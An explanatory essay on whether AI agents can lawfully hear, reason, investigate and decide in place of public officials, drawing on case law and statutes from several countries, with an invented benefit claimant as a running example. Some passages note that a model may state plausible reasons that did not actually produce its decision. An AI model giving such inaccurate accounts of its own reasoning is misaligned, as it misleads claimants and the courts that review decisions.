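# Can an AI agent perform the procedural duties of public officials?

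## Four duties of officials, and three ways an AI agent can take part

Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers. Much of it concerns procedure, meaning what an official must do before deciding a person's case, whichever way the decision goes. An official here is a person whom the law empowers to decide on behalf of a public body, such as a benefits officer, an immigration officer or a member of a parole board. In most legal systems, officials who decide about individuals must hear the person concerned, be impartial, give reasons and look into the facts. Someone who thinks an official has neglected one of these duties can usually ask a court for judicial review, in which a judge checks whether the public body decided lawfully but normally does not assess whether it decided well.

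These rules developed around human decision-makers. Public bodies can now buy software that reads a case file, questions a claimant and writes a decision letter, and many want to use it. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice to government lawyers, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of British government bodies were piloting AI or planning to use it. How much of an official's work such software could take over depends first on what the duties require.

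### The duties and where they come from

English judges developed most of the duties case by case, as common law. In the United States, the duties rest on the Due Process Clauses of the Constitution, which forbid government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Germany codified them in its Administrative Procedure Act of 1976, and the European Union included them in Article 41 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights, the right to good administration. Article 41 addresses the EU's own institutions, but the EU's Court of Justice treats good administration as a general principle that also binds national authorities when they apply EU law. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), Ferrari Zumbini compared how a range of countries treat automated decisions and found a common core of guarantees, including participation and the giving of reasons,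 with large differences in the detail.

The duty to hear requires a public body to tell people the case against them and consider their answer before it decides. According to Oxford University Press's *Due process*, a set of case notes, the Board of Works in Cooper v Board of Works (1863) demolished Cooper's house because he had given it five days' notice of the building work when the law required seven. The board argued that a statute authorised the demolition, but the court held it unlawful because the board had not given Cooper a hearing. Section 28 of the German Act requires a hearing before an authority interferes with someone's rights, and Article 41 requires one before any individual measure that would affect a person adversely.

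The landmark American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Before New York City ended someone's welfare payments, a caseworker with doubts discussed them with the recipient, a supervisor had to agree, and a letter set out the reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the record, and could send in a written statement. But the recipient could not appear before the official who made the final decision, and the Court rejected the procedure for that reason. It reasoned that most recipients could not write well enough to defend themselves on paper, and that the caseworker could not safely speak for them because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts used against them. Recipients therefore had a right to present their case orally to the decision-maker, to cross-examine adverse witnesses and to bring a lawyer.

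The duty of impartiality requires officials to decide without a personal stake, prejudgment or unequal treatment, and without the appearance of them. A licensing officer who owns a bar should not rule on a rival's application. The German Act bars officials from cases in which they or their relatives have an interest (section 20) and has a further rule for officials whose impartiality people have good grounds to doubt (section 21). Because actual bias is very hard to prove, courts mostly work with appearances. The leading English test comes from the House of Lords' *Magill v. Porter* (2001), usually cited as Porter v Magill. An auditor investigating cut-price sales of council homes in Westminster had announced his provisional findings at a televised press conference, next to a stack of ring binders with a security guard in attendance. Dame Shirley Porter, one of the people under investigation,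 argued that this showed bias. The court asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see "a real possibility" of bias. It decided that such an observer would not, because although the press conference was an exercise in self-promotion and an error of judgment, the auditor had stressed that his findings were provisional. The court gave no weight to the auditor's own lengthy declaration that he was not biased, and a language model's description of itself as neutral surely deserves none either.

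The duty to give reasons requires a public body to explain its decision well enough for the person affected to understand and challenge it. A council that refuses a student grant should give the income figure it used and the limit that figure exceeds. Section 39 of the German Act and Article 41 both impose the duty in general terms. English law has no general duty, as Sales notes, but a statute may impose one, and judges will imply one for decisions of a judicial kind or wherever fairness calls for it. In Doody, a case about the minimum terms that life prisoners must serve, Britain's highest court required the Home Secretary to show "how his mind is working". In Goldberg, the U.S. Supreme Court required only a short statement of reasons and evidence, to show that a welfare decision rested solely on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing.

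The duty to investigate requires officials to take reasonable steps to find the facts a decision depends on. For example, a tax officer who doubts an invoice calls the supplier before disallowing it. In English law, Lord Diplock said in the Tameside case of 1976 that decision-makers must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to inform themselves well enough to answer it. Under section 24 of the German Act, the authority must establish the facts itself and consider those that favour the person as well. EU law has a comparable duty of care, which requires the administration to use the most complete and reliable information possible. The duty is weaker in American due process. The Supreme Court later listed Goldberg's requirements as notice, a chance to defend oneself, a lawyer if desired, an impartial decision-maker, a decision on the record and a statement of reasons. That list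 does not include investigation, which in American benefit programmes is required mainly by statutes, regulations and the agencies' own manuals.

### The higher the stakes, the more procedure

How much an official must do under each heading varies widely. At the low end, the English High Court held in 1978 that a man who applied for a boxing manager's licence was not entitled to an oral hearing or even the gist of the reasons for refusing him. At the high end, the UK Supreme Court told the Parole Board in Osborn (2013) to hold an oral hearing whenever fairness requires one, for instance when important facts are in dispute, and to hold one if in doubt.

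American courts have a method for fixing the amount. It comes from the Supreme Court's decision in Mathews v. Eldridge, and the full opinion is in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it believed his disability had ended. The letter contained its reasons and an invitation to send more evidence. Eldridge disputed one point and replied that the agency had enough evidence already. When the benefits stopped he went to court and asked for a hearing of the Goldberg kind, before any cut-off. The Court weighed three factors:

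- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure would take the benefit away wrongly, together with the probable value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguards would cost.

Eldridge lost on all of them. Disability benefit did not depend on poverty, so a person who lost it by mistake was less likely to be destitute, although a final decision after a hearing could take more than a year. The question was medical, and doctors' written reports usually answered it, so an oral hearing would add little. Claimants could see their file and respond in writing before the payments ended. Hearings on demand would also be expensive. Opponents of the procedure pointed to the share of decisions that the agency reversed on appeal, which was 58.6% or 3.3% depending on the base. The Court replied that bare statistics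 are rarely a satisfactory measure of whether a procedure is fair. It based the rule on typical cases, which is hard on a claimant whose case is unusual.

### An invented case: Ms A

Ms A, an invented claimant, receives a disability benefit. The agency that pays it sends her a letter calling her in for a medical review. She does not come, and the agency stops the benefit. She says the letter went to an old address.

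Under the duty to hear, the agency should tell her, before the payments end, that it intends to stop them because she missed the review, and should consider what she says about the address. Sending the warning to the same old address does little to fulfil this duty. Impartiality means that whoever weighs her explanation must not assume that people who miss appointments make excuses, and must treat her like other claimants with the same story. Under Goldberg, that person should also have had no part in the decision to stop the benefit. A letter that merely repeats that she missed the review would fail the duty to give reasons, because it would not answer her only point. The agency has to state which address it used and why it thinks that address was right, or why the address makes no difference. The duty to investigate requires some easy checks: which address the agency held on the day it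 sent the letter, whether she had reported a move, and whether the letter came back.

Her case looks like Eldridge's, since both concern disability benefit, but her dispute is about the post, and perhaps whether to believe her, rather than medicine. The U.S. Supreme Court called written submissions "a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision" on questions of credibility. An American lawyer could argue for or against an oral hearing here, and an English lawyer would probably cite Osborn.

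### What an AI agent would do with the file

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in response to text. An AI agent is such a model with tools and a goal, and it takes several steps by itself. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts agents in a class of their own. A general-purpose model mostly turns one input into one output, while an agent repeatedly reasons and acts, changing things in the world. The paper also distinguishes both from hand-coded systems, which follow decision rules that programmers wrote in advance. A hand-coded system might stop Ms A's payment because the attendance field was empty, and her explanation would have no effect unless a programmer had provided for it.

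An agent might start with an instruction to review the stopped payment and propose a decision under the agency's rules. The model first outputs a request to open the file. Ordinary software opens it and adds the contents to the text the model works from, and the model then outputs its next request. The agent looks up the address history, compares the date of the move with the date of the letter, and searches the rules for what counts as a good reason for missing a review. If the record is unclear, it messages Ms A to ask when she moved and whom she told. After she replies, it writes a proposed decision with reasons.

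Each step builds on the ones before it, so if the agent opens the wrong address record early on, the mistake carries through to a fluent, well-organised letter. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that officials' supervision has to move from evaluating results afterwards to monitoring the agent while it works.

### Assist, draft, decide

An agency could use the same agent in three ways. If the agent *assists*, it prepares material, here a compiled address history and a summary of Ms A's message, and an official reads these, decides and writes the letter. If it *drafts*, it writes the decision and an official signs it. If it *decides*, its output is the decision, and the letter goes to Ms A without any official having looked at her case. Whether the law allows an agent to decide depends on statutes about computer decisions and on the rules against delegation, which means passing a legal power to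 someone other than the person the law gave it to.

Other writers use different categories. Sales distinguishes between a human in the loop, over the loop and out of the loop. A human over the loop supervises the system without taking part in individual cases, so from Ms A's point of view the agent still decides. Ferrari Zumbini sorts decisions into human, hybrid and automated ones, and her hybrid class includes both assisting and drafting. Those two are worth separating because an official given a summary still has to form a view, whereas a finished letter already contains one. The letter therefore leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

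Assisting has its own weakness, though. An official who reads only the agent's summary of Ms A's message gets her side secondhand. If the same agent also collected the evidence against her, it is in about the same position as the New York caseworker in 1970.

### Task requirements and person requirements

The duties mix two kinds of requirement. A task requirement concerns what has to happen, whoever does it, such as sending a notice, checking the address or including the grounds in the letter. A person requirement concerns who must act, or what must go on in that person's mind. Groves (2009) draws a similar line between two of the duties in *The Rule Against Bias*, where he writes that the hearing rule governs the procedure while the bias rule governs the decision-maker's "attitude or state of mind".

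A single duty can also include both task requirements and person requirements. Notice and a chance to answer are task requirements, and an agent could plainly send the notice and take in the answer. The claimant's right to address the official who decides is a person requirement. The Court in Goldberg defended it on largely practical grounds, which an agent might conceivably meet in another way. Osborn makes that harder. According to the summary of the judgment in the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment R (Osborn) v Parole Board*, a hearing serves purposes beyond accuracy, including sparing prisoners the sense of injustice that comes from having no part in a decision about their own lives.

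For the duty to give reasons, stating the grounds and the evidence is part of the task, but Doody's phrase about the Home Secretary's mind, taken literally, refers to something outside it. The duty to investigate is almost entirely a task. Impartiality concerns a state of mind, but the fair-minded observer judges it from outward facts. Some of these, such as whether like cases get like treatment, can be measured whoever or whatever decided the cases.

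Some person requirements are explicit. The auditor in Porter v Magill had to deal with the objections himself, and the House of Lords noted that the statute gave him no power to delegate that responsibility. Others are easy to miss. Sales observes that legislators will very often not have had automated decisions in mind when they enacted a duty. A word such as "consider" or "satisfied" may therefore presuppose a human being only because no other kind of decision-maker existed at the time.

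## What the wording of the law requires of the decision-maker

How far the duties presuppose a human depends first on the words legislators and judges happened to choose. Some phrases require a result without specifying who must bring it about. Some assign an act to the holder of an office. Others refer to a state of mind, for instance by requiring a minister to be satisfied of something or to stay open to argument.

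### Duties that name only a result

Article 41 of the EU Charter gives every person the right to be heard and to see their own file, without mentioning who must listen. Rules on notice and time to reply are mostly worded the same way, and a court can check from the record whether the letter went out, what it contained, and how many days the claimant had.

Section 39 of the German Administrative Procedure Act requires a written decision to state the main factual and legal grounds that led the authority to decide as it did. The authority is an institution, so the wording does not require any particular human being. It does require the stated grounds to be the ones that actually led to the decision. A letter with plausible grounds that played no part in the decision would not comply, whoever wrote it.

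### Duties that attach to an office

In 1933 the American Secretary of Agriculture lowered the maximum commissions that market agencies could charge for trading livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. An examiner had taken the testimony, an acting secretary had heard the oral argument, and the Secretary signed the order. The agencies sued, alleging that the Secretary had not read or heard any of the evidence, had not read their briefs, and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

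In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock market agencies alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum rates without hearing or reading any of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that, if this was true, the agencies had not had the "full hearing" that the statute required. The Court reasoned that findings of fact carry weight because the law assumes that the officer who makes them has considered the evidence and conscientiously drawn a conclusion from it. It described the duty as "not an impersonal obligation" but one resembling a judge's, and said that "the one who decides must hear."

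The Court allowed assistants to make inquiries, an examiner to take evidence, and competent subordinates to sift and analyse it, so long as the officer who decides also considers and appraises the evidence behind the decision. An agent that assists in these ways fits this description fairly well. Having an agent draft the decision is riskier, because an official who reads only the finished letter knows the case in much the way the Secretary allegedly knew his. The Court also said that if the assistant had both heard the argument and made the order, the only question would have been delegation. An agent that reads everything and then decides would likewise avoid the split between hearing and deciding, but it would raise the delegation question and be open to objection under the Court's comparison with a judge's conscience.

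Morgan concerned a hearing of a judicial kind, which the Court distinguished from ordinary executive work. British judges had required less a generation earlier. In Local Government Board v Arlidge (1915), the House of Lords let a government board dismiss a property owner's appeal based on an inspector's report, without showing him the report or telling him which official had decided.

English law also has a general rule that officials may act for a minister. During the Second World War a civil servant used a minister's power to requisition Carltona's factory, and the company objected that the minister had not taken the decision. A textbook chapter, *The grounds of challenge*, reprints Lord Greene's reply that public business could not go on unless responsible officials exercised ministers' powers, and that constitutionally such an official's decision is the minister's own. The civil servant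 therefore acts as the minister, strictly without any delegation, and the minister answers to Parliament for the result.

The rule has exceptions, and the wording of the power helps to identify them. A 1972 order for Northern Ireland allowed detention without trial "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone had been involved in terrorism. FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020), a set of barristers' slides, quotes this phrase alongside the provision on signatures, which allowed a junior minister to sign a detention order. In the UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)*, Gerry Adams argued that the Secretary of State still had to consider his case personally, and that nobody had shown he did. UKSCBlog's *New Judgment* (2020) reports that the Court agreed unanimously, so the detention and the convictions that followed from it were unlawful. Software plainly could not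 have made this decision for the Secretary of State, since even a junior minister could not.

Australian legislation sometimes specifies who must make a decision. The Australian Parliament's *Appendix 3* reproduces section 351 of the Migration Act 1958, under which only the Minister personally may replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant, "if the Minister thinks that it is in the public interest". Ministers received many requests and told officials to pass on only those with unique or exceptional circumstances. In 2023 the High Court of Australia's *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* held that officials who turned people away on this basis had exceeded their power, because they were in substance judging the public interest themselves. Where the law reserves a judgment for one person, it can therefore be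 unlawful for others to choose which cases that person sees. An agent that filtered requests to a minister in the same way would presumably face the same objection.

Even where legislation does not require a personal decision, Sales warns against assuming that a computer may take the civil servant's place. He doubts that the Carltona principle, which concerns properly authorised officers, extends by implication to automated systems. In his view, a statutory power to delegate to people does not necessarily cover machines either. A public body should therefore first ask whether it has the legal power to decide in this way. This question hardly arises when an active human decision-maker uses AI as an aid, but it does when people only supervise the system or take no part. In those cases, courts may also have to settle whether the output counts as a "decision" under the statute.

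### Duties that refer to a mind

"Is satisfied that" is probably the most common of these phrases. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pillay v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship* (2026) contains a current example. The Minister must cancel a visa if satisfied that the holder fails the character test because of a substantial criminal record, which includes a prison sentence of 12 months or more. A computer could check the length of a sentence in a database, so a word like "satisfied" is weak evidence that the legislature wanted human judgment. It is stronger evidence before an evaluative term. Sales gives "of good character" and "a danger to the community" as examples, and thinks that AI, "certainly at the moment", is badly suited to such judgments. That part of his argument depends on what AI systems can do, so it may become outdated sooner than the part about who holds the power.

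"Consider" has turned out to be more demanding. In 1994 Robert Tickner, the Australian minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned a bridge to Hindmarsh Island to protect places sacred to Aboriginal women. The statute required him to consider a report and the representations that came with it. Some of these arrived in envelopes for women only, so he left them to a female member of his staff. In Tickner v Chapman (1995), Australia's Federal Court held that he had not considered them. Chief Justice Black described consideration as "an active intellectual process" directed at each representation. On that standard, an official who sees Ms A's explanation only as a line in an agent's summary risks a finding that they did not consider it, though the risk is lower than it was for Tickner, who saw nothing of what the envelopes held.

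The reasoning in Doody is practical, although its phrase "how his mind is working" looks like the plainest reference to a mind. Life prisoners knew the minimum term the Home Secretary had set for them but not his reasons, and without those they could hardly find out whether he had made a mistake that a court could correct. Reasons that exposed such mistakes would serve this purpose whether a person or a machine produced them. English courts resist reasons that an official supplies only after someone has sued, since even an honest official may be tempted to fit them to the challenge. Sales suggests somewhat more tolerance for automated systems, which often cannot produce an explanation immediately. A language model can produce one in seconds, so this reason for tolerance mostly does not apply to AI agents, but whether the explanation is true is a harder question.

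The rule against fettering discretion requires officials to be willing to listen. In British Oxygen v Minister of Technology (1971), a ministry that could choose to subsidise new equipment refused to pay for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at roughly £20 each and received no subsidy for them. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. A public body that handles many applications may follow a policy as precise as a rule, provided that it remains ready to hear someone with something new to say. It must not "pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases", in the words of an older case that Sales quotes.

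Sales worries that automated systems will do this, because they apply fixed criteria or one statistical model to everybody, and someone will eventually have a relevant circumstance that the system can't take into account. He suggests that the rule against fettering may confine AI to supporting roles, such as flagging issues for an official to look into. According to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*, an Australian parliamentary committee had the same concern about a government plan for automated decisions and asked the minister to assure it that computers would not make discretionary decisions by themselves.

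The argument is strongest against hand-coded systems, since an agent can at least take in Ms A's story about the old address. But officials can also fetter their own discretion. In Lavender v Minister of Housing (1970), a housing minister had a policy of refusing permission to dig gravel on good farmland unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The court held that he had in effect handed over his decision. An official who habitually approves whatever the agent recommends has done much the same. Sales would accept the use of AI under a discretionary power if a human decision-maker can show that their oversight was more than a token gesture, that they had the authority and competence to change the result, and that they considered all the relevant data. He also sees an advantage in software, since judges increasingly value the consistent application of a published policy, which software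 is good at.

Rules on personal interest, such as section 20 of the German Act, presuppose a decision-maker with a private life. An AI agent has no relatives or property, so it satisfies them automatically, although the company that sells it may have interests of its own. Davidson v Scottish Ministers (2004) concerned a judge who had earlier promoted the disputed Act as a government law officer. It defined bias more broadly, as any factor that could prevent "the bringing of an objective judgment to bear". That could include a tendency that a model acquired in training.

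| Phrase | Source | What it assumes about the decider |
|---|---|---|
| The right to be heard before an adverse measure | EU Charter, Article 41 | Nothing beyond the ability to receive and use an answer |
| The grounds that led the authority to its decision | German Act, section 39 | That the stated grounds really operated; an institution will do |
| "The one who decides must hear" | U.S. Supreme Court, Morgan, 1936 | One identifiable decider who has considered the evidence |
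| "Responsible officials of the department" | Carltona, 1943 | A human official for whom a minister answers |
| "Where it appears to the Secretary of State" | 1972 detention order, in Adams | The Secretary of State's own view of the case |
| "May only be exercised by the Minister personally" | Migration Act 1958, section 351 | One particular person, with no substitute |
| "If the Minister is satisfied that" | Migration Act 1958, section 501(3A) | Someone who can form a view, here about a checkable fact |
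| "An active intellectual process" | Tickner v Chapman, 1995 | A mind that engages with each representation |
| "How his mind is working" | Doody, 1993 | Reasoning that the decider can disclose |
| Readiness to hear something new | British Oxygen, 1971 | The capacity to depart from a policy |
| Exclusion of interested officials and relatives | German Act, section 20 | Family, property and a career |

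These phrases are old, but English judges treat an Act as "always speaking", meaning that its words can cover things that did not exist when Parliament passed it. Sales expects judges to ask what a statutory requirement was for. If it was meant to ensure consistency, a machine may be able to meet it. He is more doubtful that a machine can meet requirements based on fairness or dignity, and philosophers disagree about whether those need a human mind.

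### Courts usually presume that the official has thought

The Morgan litigation went on for years after 1936 and made the rule much harder to enforce. When the case returned to the trial court, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the bulky record to get its drift, read the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the argument, and talked to his staff. The U.S. Supreme Court did not object to this in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), but it struck down the order because the Secretary had adopted findings prepared by the officials who had argued the government's side, and the agencies had never had a fair chance to answer them. This clearly bears on an agent that builds the case against a claimant and then drafts the decision.

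The Secretary reopened the case and made a new order, and the agencies' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and why he had disregarded a memorandum from one of his officials. In United States v. Morgan (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned in this way, because questioning a judge like this would destroy judicial responsibility and administrators deserved the same respect. The Court also rejected the agencies' claim that the Secretary was biased because he had attacked one of its earlier rulings in a letter to The New York Times. It said the law assumes Cabinet officers to be people "of conscience and intellectual discipline". Later American cases allow questions about an official's thinking mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith.

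American law requires the official to think, but in nearly all cases it presumes that the official did. English claimants face a similar obstacle because judicial review there seldom involves oral evidence or orders to disclose documents. The court relies instead on the public body's duty of candour, a duty to explain the relevant facts and reasoning truthfully. Sales would extend that duty to the period before a claim begins when an automated system made the decision. He would also let judges shift the burden of explanation to the public body if there are signs of a systematic fault.

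This matters most when an agent drafts and an official signs. The presumption applies to a signed letter however little time the official spent on the file, and a claimant who suspects that the official signed without reviewing it has few ways to prove it. The reasons for the presumption do not apply to the agent itself. Nobody has grounds to assume that a model has a conscience, and reading its logs threatens no one's independence. A court could ask which records the agent opened and in what order, which is more than the agencies were entitled to learn about the Secretary.

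### Statutes that already let computers decide

A legislature can settle whether a computer has the power to make a decision by mentioning computers expressly, and several have. Under section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998*, a benefit decision may be made by an officer acting for the Secretary of State or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". If a private contractor has the power to make the decision, the contractor's computer may make it too. Parliament has repeatedly extended the list of benefits the section covers, which now includes universal credit, the state pension and personal independence payment, the main disability benefit for adults of working age. The section does not exclude decisions that call for judgment, so read literally, it would let a computer decide whether Ms A had a good reason for missing her review.

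Section 2 removes the objection that only an officer may decide. It does not mention fair procedure, so the duties to hear and to give reasons presumably still apply. The condition about responsibility was also clearer in 1998, when the officer's department could in principle read every rule in the program. An officer responsible for running an agent built on an outside company's model may be unable to explain why it rejected someone's account.

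Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act achieves a similar result by a legal fiction. Parliament added it in 2001, according to LSJ's *computer says no automated decision making and administrative law*. The section, reprinted in Levingston's immigration law blog post *DIBP administrative decisions by computer* (2014), lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the Minister's own. The programs must run under the Minister's control and only for a listed part of migration law. In 2012, a senator asked what authority the government had for letting software invite skilled migrants to apply for visas. The official answer, in the Australian Parliament's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), was that the list covered the power to issue invitations.

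Its companion, section 495B, allows the Minister to replace a computer's decision with a more favourable one if the program was not functioning correctly. This is a sensible remedy for a coding error but is poorly suited to a language model, which may be functioning as usual when it misjudges an applicant's honesty.

Germany limits automation by the type of decision. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only where a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Related sections adjust the procedural duties:

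- Under section 24, an authority that uses automatic equipment must take account of facts supplied by the person concerned that matter in the individual case and that the automated procedure would not have found.
- Under section 28, it may leave out the prior hearing when it issues decisions with the help of automatic equipment, if the circumstances do not call for one.
- Under section 39, it may leave out the reasons on similar terms.

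The exceptions for hearings and reasons date from the original Act of 1976, when automatic equipment meant mainframes that printed notices in bulk. Their justification was that such decisions were numerous, simple and alike. That justification is weaker for an agent that writes to Ms A individually and can compose a page of reasons at almost no cost, and a court could reasonably hold that the circumstances now call for both a hearing and reasons. For German benefit cases, a parallel provision in the Social Code allows full automation unless something in the individual case gives cause for an official to deal with it. Ms A's dispute about the address would very likely be such a cause.

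Finland added rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023, after the bodies that oversee the legality of its administration had criticised agencies, including the tax authority, for automating without a clear legal basis. An authority may automate a case if it has determined beforehand that nothing in cases of that kind needs individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed whatever does. Anyone who did not get what they asked for must be able to obtain a free review by a human. The decision must also follow processing rules that people drew up in advance from the applicable law. A hand-coded system meets this requirement easily, but a language model on its own does not, because nobody wrote the rules it uses to reach an answer. An agent could perhaps prepare material that a rule-based program then uses.

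The German and Finnish limits allow machines in the cases that ordinary software already handles well, but exclude them from most cases where an agent's ability to deal with an unexpected explanation would be useful.

The UK's newest rules regulate the safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. The old article prohibited most significant decisions based solely on automated processing and then listed exceptions. The new ones generally allow such decisions:

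- Article 22A classes a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.
- Article 22B keeps a restriction for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health records. These need the person's explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest.
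- Article 22C requires the body to tell people about the decision, let them make representations, give them a way to obtain human intervention, and let them contest the result.
- Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

These articles give public bodies no new power to automate, so the answer to Sales's opening question still has to come from other legislation. They do deliberately write a requirement for a person into modern law, and much will depend on how "meaningful" is interpreted. Disability files contain a lot of health data, so Article 22B would matter in many cases like Ms A's, although an agency could argue that a decision about a missed appointment uses none. More legislation may follow, as the Law Commission of England and Wales has taken on a project on automated decisions in the public sector and New Zealand has its own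 law reform review under way.

### The duty to investigate the tool

Article 22C does not apply if a human is meaningfully involved, even if the AI's output largely determined the outcome. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, a post on the UK Constitutional Law Association's blog, Huq (2026) uses the 1976 Tameside case to fill that gap.

Tameside's council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. A newly elected council reversed the plan, which meant choosing pupils for the grammar schools within a few months, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The minister could intervene if he was satisfied that the council was acting unreasonably, and he ordered it to carry out the original plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said the minister should have asked whether the practical difficulties made it unreasonable for the council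 to proceed. Instead, the minister had concentrated on whether the selection procedure would be satisfactory, and he had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

So although "satisfied" seems to describe a private state of mind, a court could now test it by looking at the question the minister had asked and the information he had gathered. Lord Diplock said the minister must acquaint "himself" with the relevant information. When Sales quotes the passage, he changes the word to "itself" to fit a public authority, which leaves the substance of the duty unchanged.

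Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry covers the system as well as the facts of the case. The public body should find out whether the system suits the task and how reliable it is. How much the body must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. Sales suggests, more narrowly, that the duty could require a reasonable examination of the risk of bias in a system the authority chooses to use.

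The argument's weakness is that Tameside is a lenient test. Huq cites the litigation over where to rebury Richard III, in which the High Court held that an authority decides for itself how far to inquire. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, and the missing information must be so central that deciding without it is irrational. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq replies that the threshold can stay the same, because heavier reliance on a tool makes its reliability more central to a rational decision. He adds that the Court of Appeal in Balajigari (2019) considered relevant information more important where the authority's discretion was wider.

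Huq's reply is persuasive against a public body that has never tested its system. It is less helpful against one that ran a weak test and was satisfied with the results, since the court will mostly defer to that body's view that it knew enough. There is also a practical difficulty about who should inquire, because the officer who signs Ms A's letter cannot evaluate a language model, and hardly anyone would call that a reasonable step for one person with a caseload. The agency can do it, for example by measuring how often the agent picks the wrong entry from an address history, and can tell its officers the result. An officer who knows that this happens in one case in twenty has a reason to open the record before signing.

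## Arguments over whether a duty needs a human mind

Sales expects judges to ask what a statutory requirement was for, and to answer that they need a view on why a human being should decide at all. Governments have mostly asserted that one should without explaining why. According to *The right to human decision*, bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population, including the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States, have endorsed some right to have a person review important automated decisions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined the possible justifications for such a right and concluded that none worked in general.

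Defenders of human decision-makers rely on several separate arguments, which lead to different conclusions about what an agent may do. Three cases help to tell them apart:

- A camera photographs a car passing a red light, and a computer posts a fine to the owner without anyone looking at the picture.
- A minister whom the law requires to decide personally signs a hundred briefs a day. A ten-hour day leaves six minutes for each.
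- A caseworker has five minutes for each benefit file. An agent has already read the file and written the letter.

The caseworker's five minutes come from a real plan by Nevada's employment department to have AI recommend rulings on unemployment benefits, with an official called a referee checking and signing each one. The department expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes, according to Pasquale (2025) in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*.

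### Reasons need a reasoner

Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argues that to be accountable, a public body must tell anyone it acts against how the facts led to the action. He also holds that a legal decision should reflect real intellectual and emotional engagement with the case. In his view, a language model can only simulate that engagement, because it predicts the next word and has never felt what it is like to lose an income. He concludes that in many cases a human must work out the reasons in response to the claimant's arguments.

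Pasquale makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions. The red-light fine needs only a description of what the camera recorded, provided that the driver can appeal to a person reasonably soon. He objects to letters like the caseworker's. Their defenders might compare the agent to a law clerk, who also drafts for someone else's signature, but he answers that a clerk applies the law to a world the clerk has lived in. He also relays a warning that a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so an error that the referee signs without noticing may survive an appeal.

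However, reasons can serve the practical purpose they had in Doody, exposing mistakes that a court can correct, whatever the writer's experience of life. No one can look into an official's mind either, and Huq doubts that machine-learning tools are much more opaque than people. Pasquale's argument is stronger where the stated reasons must be the real ones, as under section 39 of the German Act. Although both models and officials can give false reasons, an official at least knows when they are false.

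Paul Daly, an administrative law scholar, is much more optimistic. In *You Couldn't Make it Up* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026), he repeats his earlier suggestion that generative AI could help tribunals write reasons that are more justified, transparent and intelligible than an unaided human could produce. This is plausible for the caseworker, who can write only about two lines of explanation in five minutes, while an agent could answer every point the claimant raised. But Daly thinks the appointed person must actually make the decision, so he approves of a Quebec ruling that annulled an arbitrator's award because AI had written significant parts of it.

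That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If the caseworker decides on a hunch and the agent then writes a careful page, the letter gives reasons that could support the decision, but not the reason it was made. If the agent writes first, the caseworker may never form a view. It is probably safest for the caseworker to note the conclusion and main grounds before the agent writes them up, but this takes longer than five minutes in any case that is open to serious dispute.

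### Consideration cannot be handed over

Pasquale's other argument would hold even if models reasoned perfectly. A legislature sometimes gives the duty to consider a matter to one particular person. Considering means applying one's own mind to what people have submitted, rather than reading someone else's assessment of it, so neither staff nor software can do it on that person's behalf. Pasquale relies on Tickner, the case of the unopened envelopes, and quotes Justice Kiefel's remark in it that the minister must also "appreciate who is making" the representations. He thinks a model given a long description of the claimant would only predict what an appreciative person might write.

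This fits the minister with a hundred briefs very well. Pasquale does not expect ministers to read everything. In Carrascalao, another Australian case on the duty to consider, the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, which would take over 23 hours to read at two minutes a page. Pasquale would require the minister to consider the core arguments and whatever could decide the case. If there are too many cases to do even that, he says, the country may need more ministers, or Parliament must give the power to more people.

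Civil servants now pick out the core arguments, and an agent could do it too, linking each point to its source passage so that the minister reads people's own words. The caseworker may be in a different position, because the argument for requiring a human mind depends on a legislature having assigned the thinking to someone, and a legislature can reassign it. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 does this by letting a computer decide benefit claims. With the red-light fine, there is hardly anything to consider until the driver objects.

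### Being heard by a fellow human

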